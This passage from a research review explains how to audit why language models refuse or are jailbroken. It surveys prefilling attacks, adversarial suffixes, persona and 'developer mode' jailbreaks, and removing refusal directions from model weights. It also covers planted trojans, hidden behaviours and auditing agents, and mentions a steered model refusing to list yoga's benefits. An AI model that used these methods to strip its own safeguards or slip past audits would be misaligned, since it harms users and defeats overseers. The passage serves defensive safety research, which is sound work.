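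The end of the reasoning matters too. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) finds that an internal refusal score drops sharply over the last few tokens before the answer in poorly aligned reasoning models, but drops little or not at all in better-aligned ones. Training can also move the sensitive position. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to assess the user's intent, state a decision and then reply. The changes from training spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards. An auditor who measured only the first ten tokens of the reply would miss most of these changes. Measurements of reasoning models should therefore cover the start of the reasoning, any stated decision and the start of the answer.

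### What an attacker can reveal about the opening

An attacker that gets past refusal by controlling the opening of the answer should be able to reuse the same instructions about format or the first line on many topics. Some plain requests may also succeed by chance if the attacker tries them often enough. Qi and colleagues got harmful answers to 54.9% of their requests by varying only the sampling settings. An auditor should therefore check whether plain requests in the attack distribution succeed reliably or only on some tries.

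But an attacker that writes only prompts can't set the opening directly. Let o be an opening of the answer. Then

P(harmful answer | x) = Σ P(o | x) · P(harmful answer | x, o)

where the sum runs over all possible openings. A prompt can change how likely each opening is, how likely harm is after each opening, or both, and the attacker's reward reflects only the total. A successful attack will usually produce an answer that opens agreeably, whatever the reason for its success. If a prompt disguises a request so well that the model doesn't register the harm, the model will also open agreeably.

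Prefilling separates these explanations. In this invented example, the same attack works equally well on two targets.

| Harmful answers | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, model chooses the opening | 2% | 2% |
| Attacker's prompt, model chooses the opening | 60% | 60% |
| Plain request, forced agreeable opening | 90% | 10% |
| Attacker's prompt, same forced opening | 92% | 85% |

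Once the answers to both prompts have the same opening, the attacker's prompt has almost no advantage on target A, so it must have worked mainly by changing the answer's opening. It still has a large advantage on target B, so it must affect something else there, perhaps by hiding the harm. The next step for target B would be to test controlled edits to the prompt.

An auditor can repeat the test with 1, 5, 20 and 100 forced tokens to see how far into the answer refusal reaches. Running the same test on the base model shows how much of the result comes from a model's ordinary tendency to continue the text it is given. If the provider doesn't allow prefilling, the auditor can sample many answers and compare those that begin the same way. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the requests that get an agreeable opening may be the less harmful ones.

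The forced openings should include harmless ones. When Kwon forced the model to begin its answers to harmful prompts by promising a poem, it almost never refused, but it gave no harmful instructions either. Counting refusal phrases would have recorded nearly all of those answers as successful attacks.

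## Comparing attacks with refusal signals inside the model

Prefilling can show that an attacker's prompt does more than change the opening of the answer, but it can't show what else the prompt does. An auditor who has the target's weights can look for that in its activations. The model may not have represented the request as harmful, or it may have represented the harm and still not refused. To tell these apart, the auditor needs a way to read harm and refusal from the activations. Researchers disagree about how many directions that takes and what each one represents.

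### Finding a refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its activations at the closing markers, the tokens that the chat format puts between the request and the answer. If μ is the average activation for the harmful requests and ν is the average for the harmless ones, the direction is

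r = μ − ν

Let r̂ be r divided by its length, and let r̂ · x be the sum of the products of matching numbers in r̂ and an activation x. Then the two tests are

removal: x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

addition: x′ = x + r

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Two harmful requests give (3, 7) and (5, 5), and two harmless ones give (0, 3) and (2, 1). The averages are (4, 6) and (1, 2), so r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). For the harmful request at (5, 5), r̂ · x is 7. Removal subtracts 7 times r̂, or (4.2, 5.6), and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The harmless request at (2, 1) ends up at the same point, so later layers would receive the same input for both requests. Adding r to (2, 1) gives (5, 5), where the harmful request was. In a real model, with thousands of numbers per token, the two activations would still differ in other ways.

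Every layer and token position gives a different candidate for r. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that worked best on a separate set of requests. Removing it at every layer and token made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, and adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing r hardly changed the models' scores on tests of knowledge and maths, so it hadn't broken them.

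Removing the direction didn't always stop refusals, though. Afterward, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of requests from HarmBench when it had no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), but to 4.4% with its default one. For Qwen 72B, the rate was about 78% either way. In Llama-2, the system prompt presumably helps cause refusals through some mechanism that doesn't depend on this direction.

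It is also unclear whether the direction represents refusal. Arditi and colleagues caution that it might represent harm or danger instead. We can't tell which from their data, because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones. Harm and refusal therefore coincide, much as theft and the word "steal" do in the ten-request example.

### One suffix in one small model

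The same team examined how an adversarial suffix affects the refusal direction. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually meaningless to a human reader, that a search program finds and that gets past refusal when added to the end of a request. The team ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful requests with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal signal at the last token stayed strong with the random suffix, but with the adversarial suffix it was about as weak as for harmless requests.

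The eight attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) that contribute most to the refusal direction normally attend mostly to the request. With the adversarial suffix, they attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less to the refusal direction. This shift in attention is a plausible cause of the weaker signal. A direct test would be to restore the heads' attention to the request and see whether the model refuses again.

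Arditi and colleagues warn that this analysis covers a single suffix in a single model and doesn't fully explain how such suffixes work. A trained attacker model also tends to write fluent prompts, which may get past refusal in some other way. Earlier work found that adversarial suffixes hardly change a model's representation of harmfulness, which seems to conflict with this result. Both findings could be right if harmfulness and refusal are separate signals.

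### More than one direction

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) applied the same formula to eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crime, to answer questions with missing information, and to answer questions that assume the model has a body. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between any two of the resulting directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

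These directions had much the same effect when the team added them to the activations. At the strengths in the main comparison, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% of those it should answer. Rates this high could hide differences between the directions, but the trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals was also similar at weaker strengths. The wording of the refusals did differ. The direction from questions about having a body led the model to stress that it isn't human, while several others, including the crime direction, led to moral judgments or professional disclaimers.

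Removing directions gave a different result. On a mixed pool of prompts that the models had refused, removing the direction for one kind of refusal stopped between 0.9% and 73.5% of refusals in Qwen-7B, and never more than 14.1% in Gemma. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds stopped 87.1% in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama-3-8B and 81.1% in Gemma. Removing a single direction can therefore still stop most refusals if the prompts used to compute it are varied enough. An auditor who computes a direction from requests about one topic could easily miss an attack's effect on refusals of requests about another.

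A single direction may not fully account for refusal in larger models that reason before they answer. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, removed one or more directions from several Qwen models and measured how often they then gave harmful answers to plain harmful requests.

| Model | No removal | One direction (difference of averages) | Five directions (Winninger's method) |
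|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 65% | 96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20% | 80% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 51% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 7% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 6% | 19% |

Removing one direction worked on Qwen2.5-7B, which is nearly as large as Qwen3-8B, and on the older Qwen 72B, which is far larger, so size can't be the whole explanation. The Qwen3 models are reasoning models and the other two aren't, so training to reason may have made refusal depend on more than one direction.

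Winninger also removed random directions. This left the refusals of the 8B and 14B models unchanged, but raised the smallest model's rate of harmful answers from 22% to 45%. Much of the effect in that model may therefore come from any disturbance to the activations. The additional directions are also hard to interpret. In Qwen3-8B, adding the main direction caused refusals of harmless requests, but adding the second one soon produced nonsense, and the remaining three did little or nothing. These four additional directions don't meet the usual definition of a refusal direction, although removing them along with the main one clearly weakens refusal.

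### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harm from refusal by including models' mistakes, both harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They compared activations at the last token of the request and at the last closing marker. At the end of the request, the mistakes grouped by harm, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer resembled other harmful requests. By the last closing marker, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer. In a forum post on the paper, the team adds that leaving out the closing markers makes models refuse much less, which suggests that refusal often forms there.

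The team computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the request. According to Zhao and colleagues' slides, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama-2. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the two differ. The team therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

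This is good evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged, because a direction that simply favours negative words would also produce "No". In one example from the slides, which uses a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changes the correct "Certainly" to "No". When a reader of the forum post objected that answering "No" differs from declining to answer, the team replied that the direction elicits refusal words directly, which may be shallower than a true refusal.

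Zhao and colleagues also report that the harmfulness signal stayed largely the same after fine-tuning that made models accept harmful requests, so a model can stop refusing harmful requests and still represent them internally as harmful.

### Whether one direction makes refusal shallow

Refusal training may have taught the model something complex even if a single direction controls refusal, because removing or adding that direction changes the signal after the model has computed it. Suppose a program decides whether a number is prime and stores the result in one bit. Flipping the bit always reverses the answer, whether the program tests for primality correctly or only checks that the number is odd. To find out which it does, one has to try a number like 9, for which the two methods give different answers.

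The probability that the model refuses prompt x can be written as P(refusal | x) = σ(s(x)), where s(x) is the strength of the refusal signal and σ turns it into a probability. Directly changing s shows that refusal depends on s, but it doesn't show how s depends on the prompt, and that relationship could be very complicated.

Some evidence suggests that a lot happens in the model before the refusal signal. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to study two models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once, and people can often work out what a feature responds to. The team found some features that mattered for refusing all seven categories of harm they tested, which they call refusal features, and others that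 mattered for only some categories, which they call harm features.

Forcing the harm features to strongly negative values weakened the refusal features by 48% in Gemma-2-2B and 51% in Llama-3.1-8B. Doing the same to random sets of features a hundred times larger weakened them by 5% and 19%. This is what one would expect if several detectors for different harms feed a common output. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories than refusal directions do, which also suggests this structure.

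Refusal can also fail at a step before the shared signal, when the model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) finds that the same refusal direction works across languages, but that in many of them the models make this distinction poorly. The paper identifies this as a key reason attacks in those languages succeed. Spreading the refusal signal over more directions would not fix this problem.

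None of this shows that the computation behind the signal is good, since a single direction could equally carry the result of a word check. Having more directions doesn't make refusal deep either, because a model could have five that each respond to their own list of words. But a single direction does create a single point of failure. Someone with the weights can remove it, and any prompt that weakens it enough, for whatever reason, should succeed. An auditor still has to find out what weakens it, and controlled edits are the most direct way to do that.

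### What successful attacks change

Jain and colleagues studied attacks on a small model trained on an artificial language. Safety training had made small changes to the model's weights. These changes mainly affected unsafe requests, separating their activations from those of safe requests. They had little effect on successful attacks, and the more effective a type of attack was, the closer its activations were to those of safe requests. The team confirmed in real Llama models that safety training separates the activations of safe and unsafe requests. However, an attack's activations might resemble those of a safe request because the model did not detect the harm, or because it detected the harm but was going to comply anyway.

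Studies that measure the harm signal separately from the refusal signal differ on whether successful attacks weaken it. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that successful attacks lowered the harm signal at the end of the request in most of the models it tested. Zhao and colleagues found that some attacks weaken the refusal signal while the harm signal stays strong. The kind of attack may explain the difference. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals for successful prompts from three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and found a different pattern for each attack.

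| Kind of attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | stays high | falls |
| Rewriting the request | falls | stays high |
| Hiding the request in code | falls | falls |

The result for rewritten requests is puzzling, because a strong refusal signal should have led to a refusal. This may be because Chua and colleagues measured the signal at a late layer, where a direction may reflect refusal without controlling it. They used layer 27 of 32, where the harm and refusal directions differ most, while Joad and colleagues got their best results on a closely related Llama model with directions from layers 12 and 16.

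During the answer, both signals became strong again for the persona and rewriting attacks, and partly recovered for the code attack. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, but too late to change its answer. But as with Zhang and colleagues' classifier, the later signals may only reflect the harmful text already written.

Yeo and colleagues compared disguised harmful prompts with explicit versions of the same requests. For successful attacks, they kept only pairs whose explicit version the model refused. Refusal features were 73% weaker in Gemma and 40% weaker in Llama when the disguised prompt succeeded, compared with 18% and 10% when it failed. Harm features were 49% and 10% weaker when it succeeded, and 30% and 5% weaker when it failed. In Llama, successful attacks therefore seem to have mostly weakened refusal features and had little effect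 on harm features. But the team counted a feature as a refusal feature if it mattered for all categories, which would include a feature for harmfulness in general. Some of the apparent loss of refusal could therefore be a loss of harm detection.

Averages like these can also hide differences between prompts. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, analyse one successful jailbreak at a time. Their method, LOCA, starts with a refused request and a disguised version that succeeded. At each step, it copies the value of one sparse-autoencoder feature, at one token, from the refused version into the disguised one. It chooses the change estimated to bring the model's prediction for the first token of the answer closest to the original refusal, then recalculates the estimates before the next step. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average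 of six to eight changes in early layers restored the first token of the refusal, while two earlier methods generally failed even with 20. Most of the changes in early layers were at tokens of the request. In middle layers, more were at the closing markers, which would be expected if the model computes the refusal signal from the request and stores it at those markers.

In one case, an attack told the model that it was in a special mode for developers. The model refused again after two changes, which strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests and weakened one that responds to harmless requests for code. In an earlier layer, restoring the refusal took five changes. The last one strengthened a feature for mostly harmless questions, but Kumar and Ahuja think they have probably misinterpreted that feature.

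LOCA shows which changes are enough to restore a refusal, but these may differ from the changes the attack made. If a prompt succeeds by making a request look like programming, strengthening a harm feature might still restore the refusal. The method also targets the first token of the answer, so a restored refusal could depend only on the answer's opening.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) asked whether different attacks share a mechanism. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods, and trained classifiers to predict which would succeed from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The classifiers were right at least 70% of the time in all five models and over 80% in three. When they were tested on a method left out of their training data, accuracy was often below chance. The researchers concluded that different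 attacks exploit different features.

That conclusion is plausible, but there is a simpler explanation for the poor transfer. On Llama-3.1-8B, the median attack method succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%. A classifier could therefore predict success well by identifying the attack method. It would then fail on an unfamiliar method even if all methods worked the same way. An auditor can avoid this by training the classifier on successes and failures of the same kind of prompt. Kirch and colleagues' steering experiments are stronger evidence that some of what makes attacks succeed may not lie along any single direction. Changes to the activations had larger and more reliable effects when a nonlinear classifier guided them than when a linear one did.

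### Sorting an attacker's successful prompts

These results suggest a way to sort the successful prompts of a trained attacker. It is only a proposal, and no known study has tried it on such prompts. For each prompt, the auditor measures the harm signal at the end of the request and the refusal signal at the closing markers, and puts both on a common scale:

score = (v · x − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

Here v is the harm or refusal direction, x is the activation, m₁ is the average of v · x over plain harmful requests that the target refuses, and m₀ is the average over matched harmless ones. A typical refused harmful request scores 1, and a typical harmless one scores 0. In this invented example, the attacker uses three kinds of prompt.

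| Prompts | Harm score | Refusal score | Target's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 1.0 | 1.0 | refusal |
| Technical wording | 0.2 | 0.1 | harmful |
| Role-play | 0.9 | 0.2 | harmful |
| Demand for a fixed format | 0.9 | 0.9 | harmful |

When an attack uses technical wording, both the harm representation and the refusal signal weaken. This suggests that the target learned to refuse requests it represents as harmful, but represents them that way only in some wordings. Controlled edits to the wording could show which words or topics the harm representation depends on.

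When an attack uses role-play, the target still detects the harm, but the refusal signal is weak. Training seems to have linked harm to refusal only under certain conditions, perhaps because few harmful requests in the training data involved a fictional character. Training the target to detect more kinds of harm would probably not help much.

When the attack demands a fixed format, both signals remain but the target still complies. Refusal may depend on the first words of the answer, and the format may rule out the words that usually begin a refusal. The auditor can check this by forcing the answer's opening words. But this group will also include attacks that the method misclassifies. For example, the result will look the same if the target uses several refusal directions and the attack weakens one that the auditor didn't measure.

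An auditor can test this sorting by restoring the missing signal to its usual level. For the technical prompts, restoring the harm signal should bring back both the refusal signal and the refusals. For role-play, restoring the refusal signal should bring back the refusals, while raising the harm signal from 0.9 to 1 should have little effect. For the format demand, restoring either signal should make little difference. If these predictions fail, the scores don't explain why the prompts succeeded.

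These tests need random directions of the same size for comparison, since even random signals restored some refusals in Kwon's experiments.

Failed prompts are as important as successful ones, because refusal features weaken somewhat even when an attack fails. If the refusal score is 0.2 in successful role-play prompts and 0.3 in refused ones, the weak signal probably doesn't determine whether an attack succeeds.

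An auditor also needs to score matched harmless prompts written in the attacker's style. For example, role-play might lower every prompt's harm score by 0.5. Harmful requests would then score 0.5 instead of 1, and harmless ones −0.5 instead of 0. The target would still distinguish the two as well as before, but an auditor who looked only at the harmful prompts would wrongly conclude that it had lost half of that ability.

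The harm direction may itself follow a superficial cue. The forum post *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* warns that such directions can pick up wording or sentence structure, and that they often look better than they are when tested on data similar to the data used to find them. If the direction mostly follows alarming words, any attacker that paraphrases will seem to hide the harm, even when the target still detects it. The auditor should therefore test the direction with the same two-by-two design used for refusal. Harmfulness directions also differ between categories, so the auditor may need separate ones for categories such as fraud and violence.

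Some prompts won't fit any of the three groups. For example, the rewritten requests in Chua and colleagues' study had a low harm signal and a high refusal signal, yet they succeeded. Before interpreting such a case, the auditor should repeat the measurement at a layer where removing the refusal direction stops refusals.

Finally, the auditor can run the same prompts through the version of the model from before refusal training, using a harm direction computed for that version. If technical wording lowers the harm score there too, the blind spot existed before refusal training, which failed to correct it. If it lowers the score only in the target model, refusal training probably created the blind spot.

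## Trying the audit on models with known flaws

Attacks, controlled edits and internal measurements can all point to the same cue and still be wrong or miss a second one. An auditor can't check this on an ordinary target, because nobody knows which cues it learned. The auditor can therefore start with models in which somebody has planted a cue, just as doctors first try a new blood test on people whose condition they already know.

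In such a trial, a hit is a planted cue that the auditor names, and a miss is one the auditor doesn't name. A false alarm is a named cue that refusal doesn't depend on. Getting harmful answers doesn't count as a hit, because a prompt can work for reasons the auditor never identifies. The trial also needs models with no planted cue. Otherwise an auditor who reports a cue every time would look better than one who sometimes reports nothing.

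### Trigger words that matched the training data

The clearest precedent is *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, which does not involve refusal. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) attacked models trained on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and the model classifies the hypothesis as following from the premise (entailment), conflicting with it (contradiction) or doing neither (neutral).

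The team searched for a single word that, placed before the hypothesis, would push as many examples as possible toward a chosen label. Starting from "the", the search used the models' gradients at each step to estimate which replacement words would most favor that label over a batch of examples, then tried the best candidates. The word "nobody" made one model label 99.43% of entailment examples as contradictions. Accuracy on entailment examples also fell to 0.5% in a model the search had not used.

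To find out why, Wallace and colleagues measured how strongly each word in the hypotheses goes with each label, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log[ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

Suppose a dataset has 900 hypotheses, 300 for each label. "Nobody" occurs in 30 of them, and 27 of those are contradictions. Then p(word, label) is 0.03, p(word) is 0.033 and p(label) is 0.333. "Nobody" therefore occurs in contradictions 2.7 times as often as it would by chance, which gives it a PMI of 0.99. A word that occurs equally often with all three labels has a PMI of 0. A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, would have a PMI of 1.10, higher than "nobody". The team therefore added 100 to the counts, which pulls the scores of rare words toward zero.

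"Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in the data, and all ten trigger words listed for that label were in the top 3%. Instead of searching for triggers, the team then used the words with the highest PMI as attacks. Placing "no", "tv" or "naked" before the hypothesis cut one model's accuracy on entailment examples from 89% to between 1% and 4%. Adding "nobody" might change what a sentence means, but adding "tv" hardly turns a true statement into a contradiction, so the model must have learned that association from the data.

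This is close to the goal of a refusal audit, because the attack revealed a cue that was independently confirmed in the training data. The approach worked less well on a second task, in which models find the answer to a question in a paragraph. Attacks built from high-PMI words were only slightly better than inserting the false answer alone. The team learned more by cutting each question down to its question word. The attacks then succeeded on 96% of "why" questions and 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions. The model was therefore mostly selecting text that fitted the type of question, which word counts alone would not have revealed.

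### What a failed attack can hide

The same attack was much less effective on contradictions. The best trigger words lowered accuracy by about 90 points on entailment examples but by only 8 to 19 points on contradictions, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues suspected a different bias, in which models tend to predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats many words from the premise. One fixed word can't increase that overlap for every example, so the attack couldn't exploit this bias.

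This could explain why few contradictions became entailments, but not why so few became neutral. In one model, the word "sad" turned 94% of entailment examples neutral, while the most effective word for contradictions turned only 36% of them neutral. In *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, Verma and Agarwal (2024) found a similar pattern in a newer model, where accuracy fell from 90% to 26% on entailment examples but only from 91% to 84% on contradictions. They argue that contradictions already contain more words tied to their label, which an added word has to outweigh. This could also explain why so few became neutral. A direct test would be to attack only contradictions that lack such words.

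On either explanation, the model was using a shortcut on the examples where the attack failed. If Verma and Agarwal are right, the shortcut also caused the attack to fail. So an auditor can't conclude that refusal tracks harm just because an attacker failed. For example, an attacker that writes only single messages can't reveal that a target refuses less after several friendly exchanges.

### Planted flaws in image classifiers

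Researchers have gone further with image classifiers, partly because people can look at an attack and describe it. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) altered the internal signals of an image generator to produce patches that fool a classifier. The patches that made it mistake bees for flies contained colored circles, which suggested that such circles might cause the error. The team tested this by pasting a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

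The traffic light serves the same purpose as a controlled edit. The patch might have worked through a pattern people can't see, but a photograph chosen only for its colored circles is unlikely to contain that pattern. The evidence is still thin, because Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural images for most attacks and displayed the 6 of 50 pictures on which each attack worked best. They call the evaluation a proof of concept.

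A later benchmark, from *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023), made it possible to check results against known flaws. The team planted 12 flaws, called trojans, in a classifier by changing a small share of its training images. Four responded to a small patch, four to the style of the whole image, and four to an ordinary object such as a fork.

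The team first tested 16 attribution tools, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the classifier's decision. Even on images that contained the planted patch, most of them struggled to beat a simple edge detector. The team then tested seven existing methods that synthesise images to trigger a given mistake, along with two new ones. For each method, 100 people looked at the results and tried to pick the planted trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No method led people to the right answer more than 50% of the time on average. The 2021 method and the two new ones, which build on it, were among the best.

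None of the methods reliably revealed the style trojans, although these worked on 82% to 100% of images, compared with 31% to 43% for the ordinary-object trojans. A strong flaw can therefore be hard to find. People may have trouble describing a property of the whole image, and a refusal cue such as a formal tone might likewise be harder to name than a single word. An auditor also has no list of eight options to choose from.

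### Working attacks that miss the planted trigger

A 2023 competition tested the difference between exploiting a flaw and identifying it. The organisers fine-tuned a language model to produce 100 specific texts, each in response to ten different triggers (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*). Entrants received all the texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

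Entrants found it much easier to make the model produce the texts than to recover the planted triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best entries scored about 0.17 on recall, which measures how closely the guesses matched the wording of the true triggers. Random sentences of a similar kind scored 0.14. Most of the successful attacks had found triggers that nobody planted.

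Another competition asked entrants to find a planted string that switches off a model's refusals. *Competition Report* (2024) gives each string a score, with lower scores meaning more harmful answers. The winning string scored −6.97, close to the planted string's −7.14, while the score with no string was 2.50. The winning string shared a few characters with the planted one, but the runner-up's shared more. Sorting the two by how well they worked would therefore have ranked the less similar string first.

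Both competitions required exact strings, a stricter standard than an audit needs. An auditor who finds that a model refuses requests with violent verbs has learned something, even without the full list of verbs. But researchers evaluating the method can't use attack success as a substitute for hits.

### Agents that audit fine-tuned models

More recent trials use language models as the auditors. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an agent meant to catch customers who use a company's fine-tuning service to remove a model's safeguards. The agent could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run a benchmark of harmful requests. It then scored the fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10. The researchers ran 20 audits on each of eight kinds of attack and five harmless jobs.

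With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. There were only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so 1% means a single false alarm. With a threshold strict enough to remove that false alarm, detection fell to 6.2%. Calibrating the audit for refusal would need many more clean models, so that the detection rate doesn't depend so heavily on one result.

The agent most often missed an attack called subliminal learning, in which the model trains on harmless-looking number sequences written by a misaligned model. It also had trouble with a cipher that hides a message in the last words of lines of verse. When only 1% of the data was harmful, the agent usually missed the harmful examples until it got a tool that summarised the whole dataset.

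Some of the false alarms were partly right. One harmless job used the Alpaca instructions, and when the agent wrote a request in a simple code, the resulting model listed ways of destroying property, though the original model had refused. A trial of refusal audits will have the same problem, because a target can have real cues that nobody planted. The organisers should test an unexpected answer with controlled edits before counting it as a false alarm.

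Access to the training data made a large difference. At the same 1% false-positive rate, an agent that could only question the two models detected 1.4% of attacks. That isn't encouraging for an audit that relies on prompts and answers, although this agent's audits usually lasted about 20 turns, while a trained attacker makes thousands of attempts. Egler and colleagues were also trying to determine whether a job was malicious, rather than which cue a model uses.

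Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) asked their agent to name each model's flaw. Their benchmark, *AuditBench*, contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. The agent named the behavior in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which samples many text continuations from the model. But the agent could make ten guesses per run, with no penalty for wrong ones.

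Success also depended on how the model learned the behavior. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behavior, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. A refusal audit tested on only one kind of training could therefore look much better or worse than it is. None of the 14 behaviors is a false refusal cue. The closest is withholding information when users might harm animals, which the agent found in 60 of 64 runs when it could only chat with the model.

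### A calibration for refusal

No known study from 2025 or 2026 has planted false refusal cues and asked auditors to find them without telling them which models have the cues. The closest is *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (Jia and Wu, 2026). Jia and Wu fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions with a label such as "(Reward: 5)" and varied how often the label marked the correct option. The training answer was always correct. They then tested the models on science questions with the label on a wrong option. Models trained with an always-reliable label chose that option 94.6% of the time, compared with 5.3% for models whose label had been right only half the time. Without labels, the first group still answered 86% of the questions correctly, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

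Jia and Wu used no trained attacker and no blinded auditors, and only a small side experiment concerned refusal. But they showed that researchers can plant a cue at a chosen strength without a single wrong answer in the data. The same could work for refusal. With 1,000 training requests, half of them harmful, the organisers could distribute a cue like this:

| Cue agrees with harm | Harmful, with cue | Harmful, without cue | Harmless, with cue | Harmless, without cue |
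|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of requests | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 90% of requests | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 |
| 100% of requests | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

In every row, the model learns to refuse all the harmful requests and answer all the harmless ones. At 50%, the cue doesn't predict refusal, so those copies are the clean models. At 100%, the model could ignore harm altogether. Several levels between 80% and 100% would be useful, because in Jia and Wu's tests on maths questions, models switched from mostly ignoring the label to mostly following it at a reliability of around 0.86 to 0.94.

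The cues should include single words, properties of the whole prompt such as tone, and relations between two parts of a conversation. The organisers should also use more than one training method. Before the trial, they need to check with controlled edits that each copy depends on its cue, since failing to find a cue the model never learned isn't a miss.

Someone outside the audit team then gives the copies random names. The auditors train an attacker against each copy with the same settings, study its prompts and commit to one answer, which can be "no cue". A second group of auditors should get prompts from an attacker trained against a different copy, without being told. If both groups score equally well, the correct answers come from good guessing or from the auditors' own questions to the model, not from the attacker's prompts.

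The number of copies limits what such a trial can show. If auditors name the cue in 24 of 40 planted copies, the hit rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 74%. If they raise no false alarms on 20 clean copies, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. Results should also be reported separately for each cue strength, because an audit that finds only cues with 100% agreement would be of little use on messier data.

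A good score would still not guarantee success on ordinary models. The 2023 image benchmark paper and *AuditBench* both warn that planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own. A poor score would be more informative, since an audit that misses strong planted cues is unlikely to find subtler ones.

The organisers could narrow this gap by adding a flaw that nobody planted but whose source is known, such as WildGuard's tendency to pass harmful answers that open with a refusal. Auditors who haven't heard of the problem could train an attacker to get harmful answers past WildGuard, then try to work out why it succeeds. Feng and colleagues found that each of six refusal wordings worked against all seven classifiers they tested at least some of the time, but the most effective wording varied. The organisers should therefore count "refusal phrases" as a hit and not require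 a particular sentence.

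## Retraining on the diagnosis and attacking again

Trials with planted cues show how often auditors find the right cue, but not whether they found it in a particular model. An auditor can check a diagnosis by retraining the model to correct the diagnosed problem and then attacking it again. If the model refuses mainly because of alarming words, training that removes this dependence should stop new attacks that work by avoiding such words. It should do less against attacks that work in other ways, and the model should still answer harmless requests.

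### Why a repair needs a control

To fix a dependence on alarming words, the auditor would fine-tune the target to refuse plainly worded harmful requests and to answer harmless requests that contain alarming words. In this training data, alarming words no longer predict refusal.

Attacks would probably succeed less often after retraining even if the diagnosis were wrong, because almost any further training on refusals makes a model refuse more. The auditor therefore needs a control, which is another copy of the target trained on attack prompts chosen at random. Both copies should get the same number of examples and training steps, and the same share of harmless requests. The random prompts should come from several attackers, because nearly all the prompts from one collapsed attacker might exploit the suspected cue, and the control would then hardly differ from the repair.

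In this invented example, the first two rows give success rates for new attacks.

| | Original | Control | Repair, right diagnosis | Repair, wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that exploit the named cue | 60% | 35% | 8% | 36% |
| Unrelated attacks | 40% | 25% | 33% | 24% |
| Harmless requests refused | 5% | 9% | 6% | 9% |

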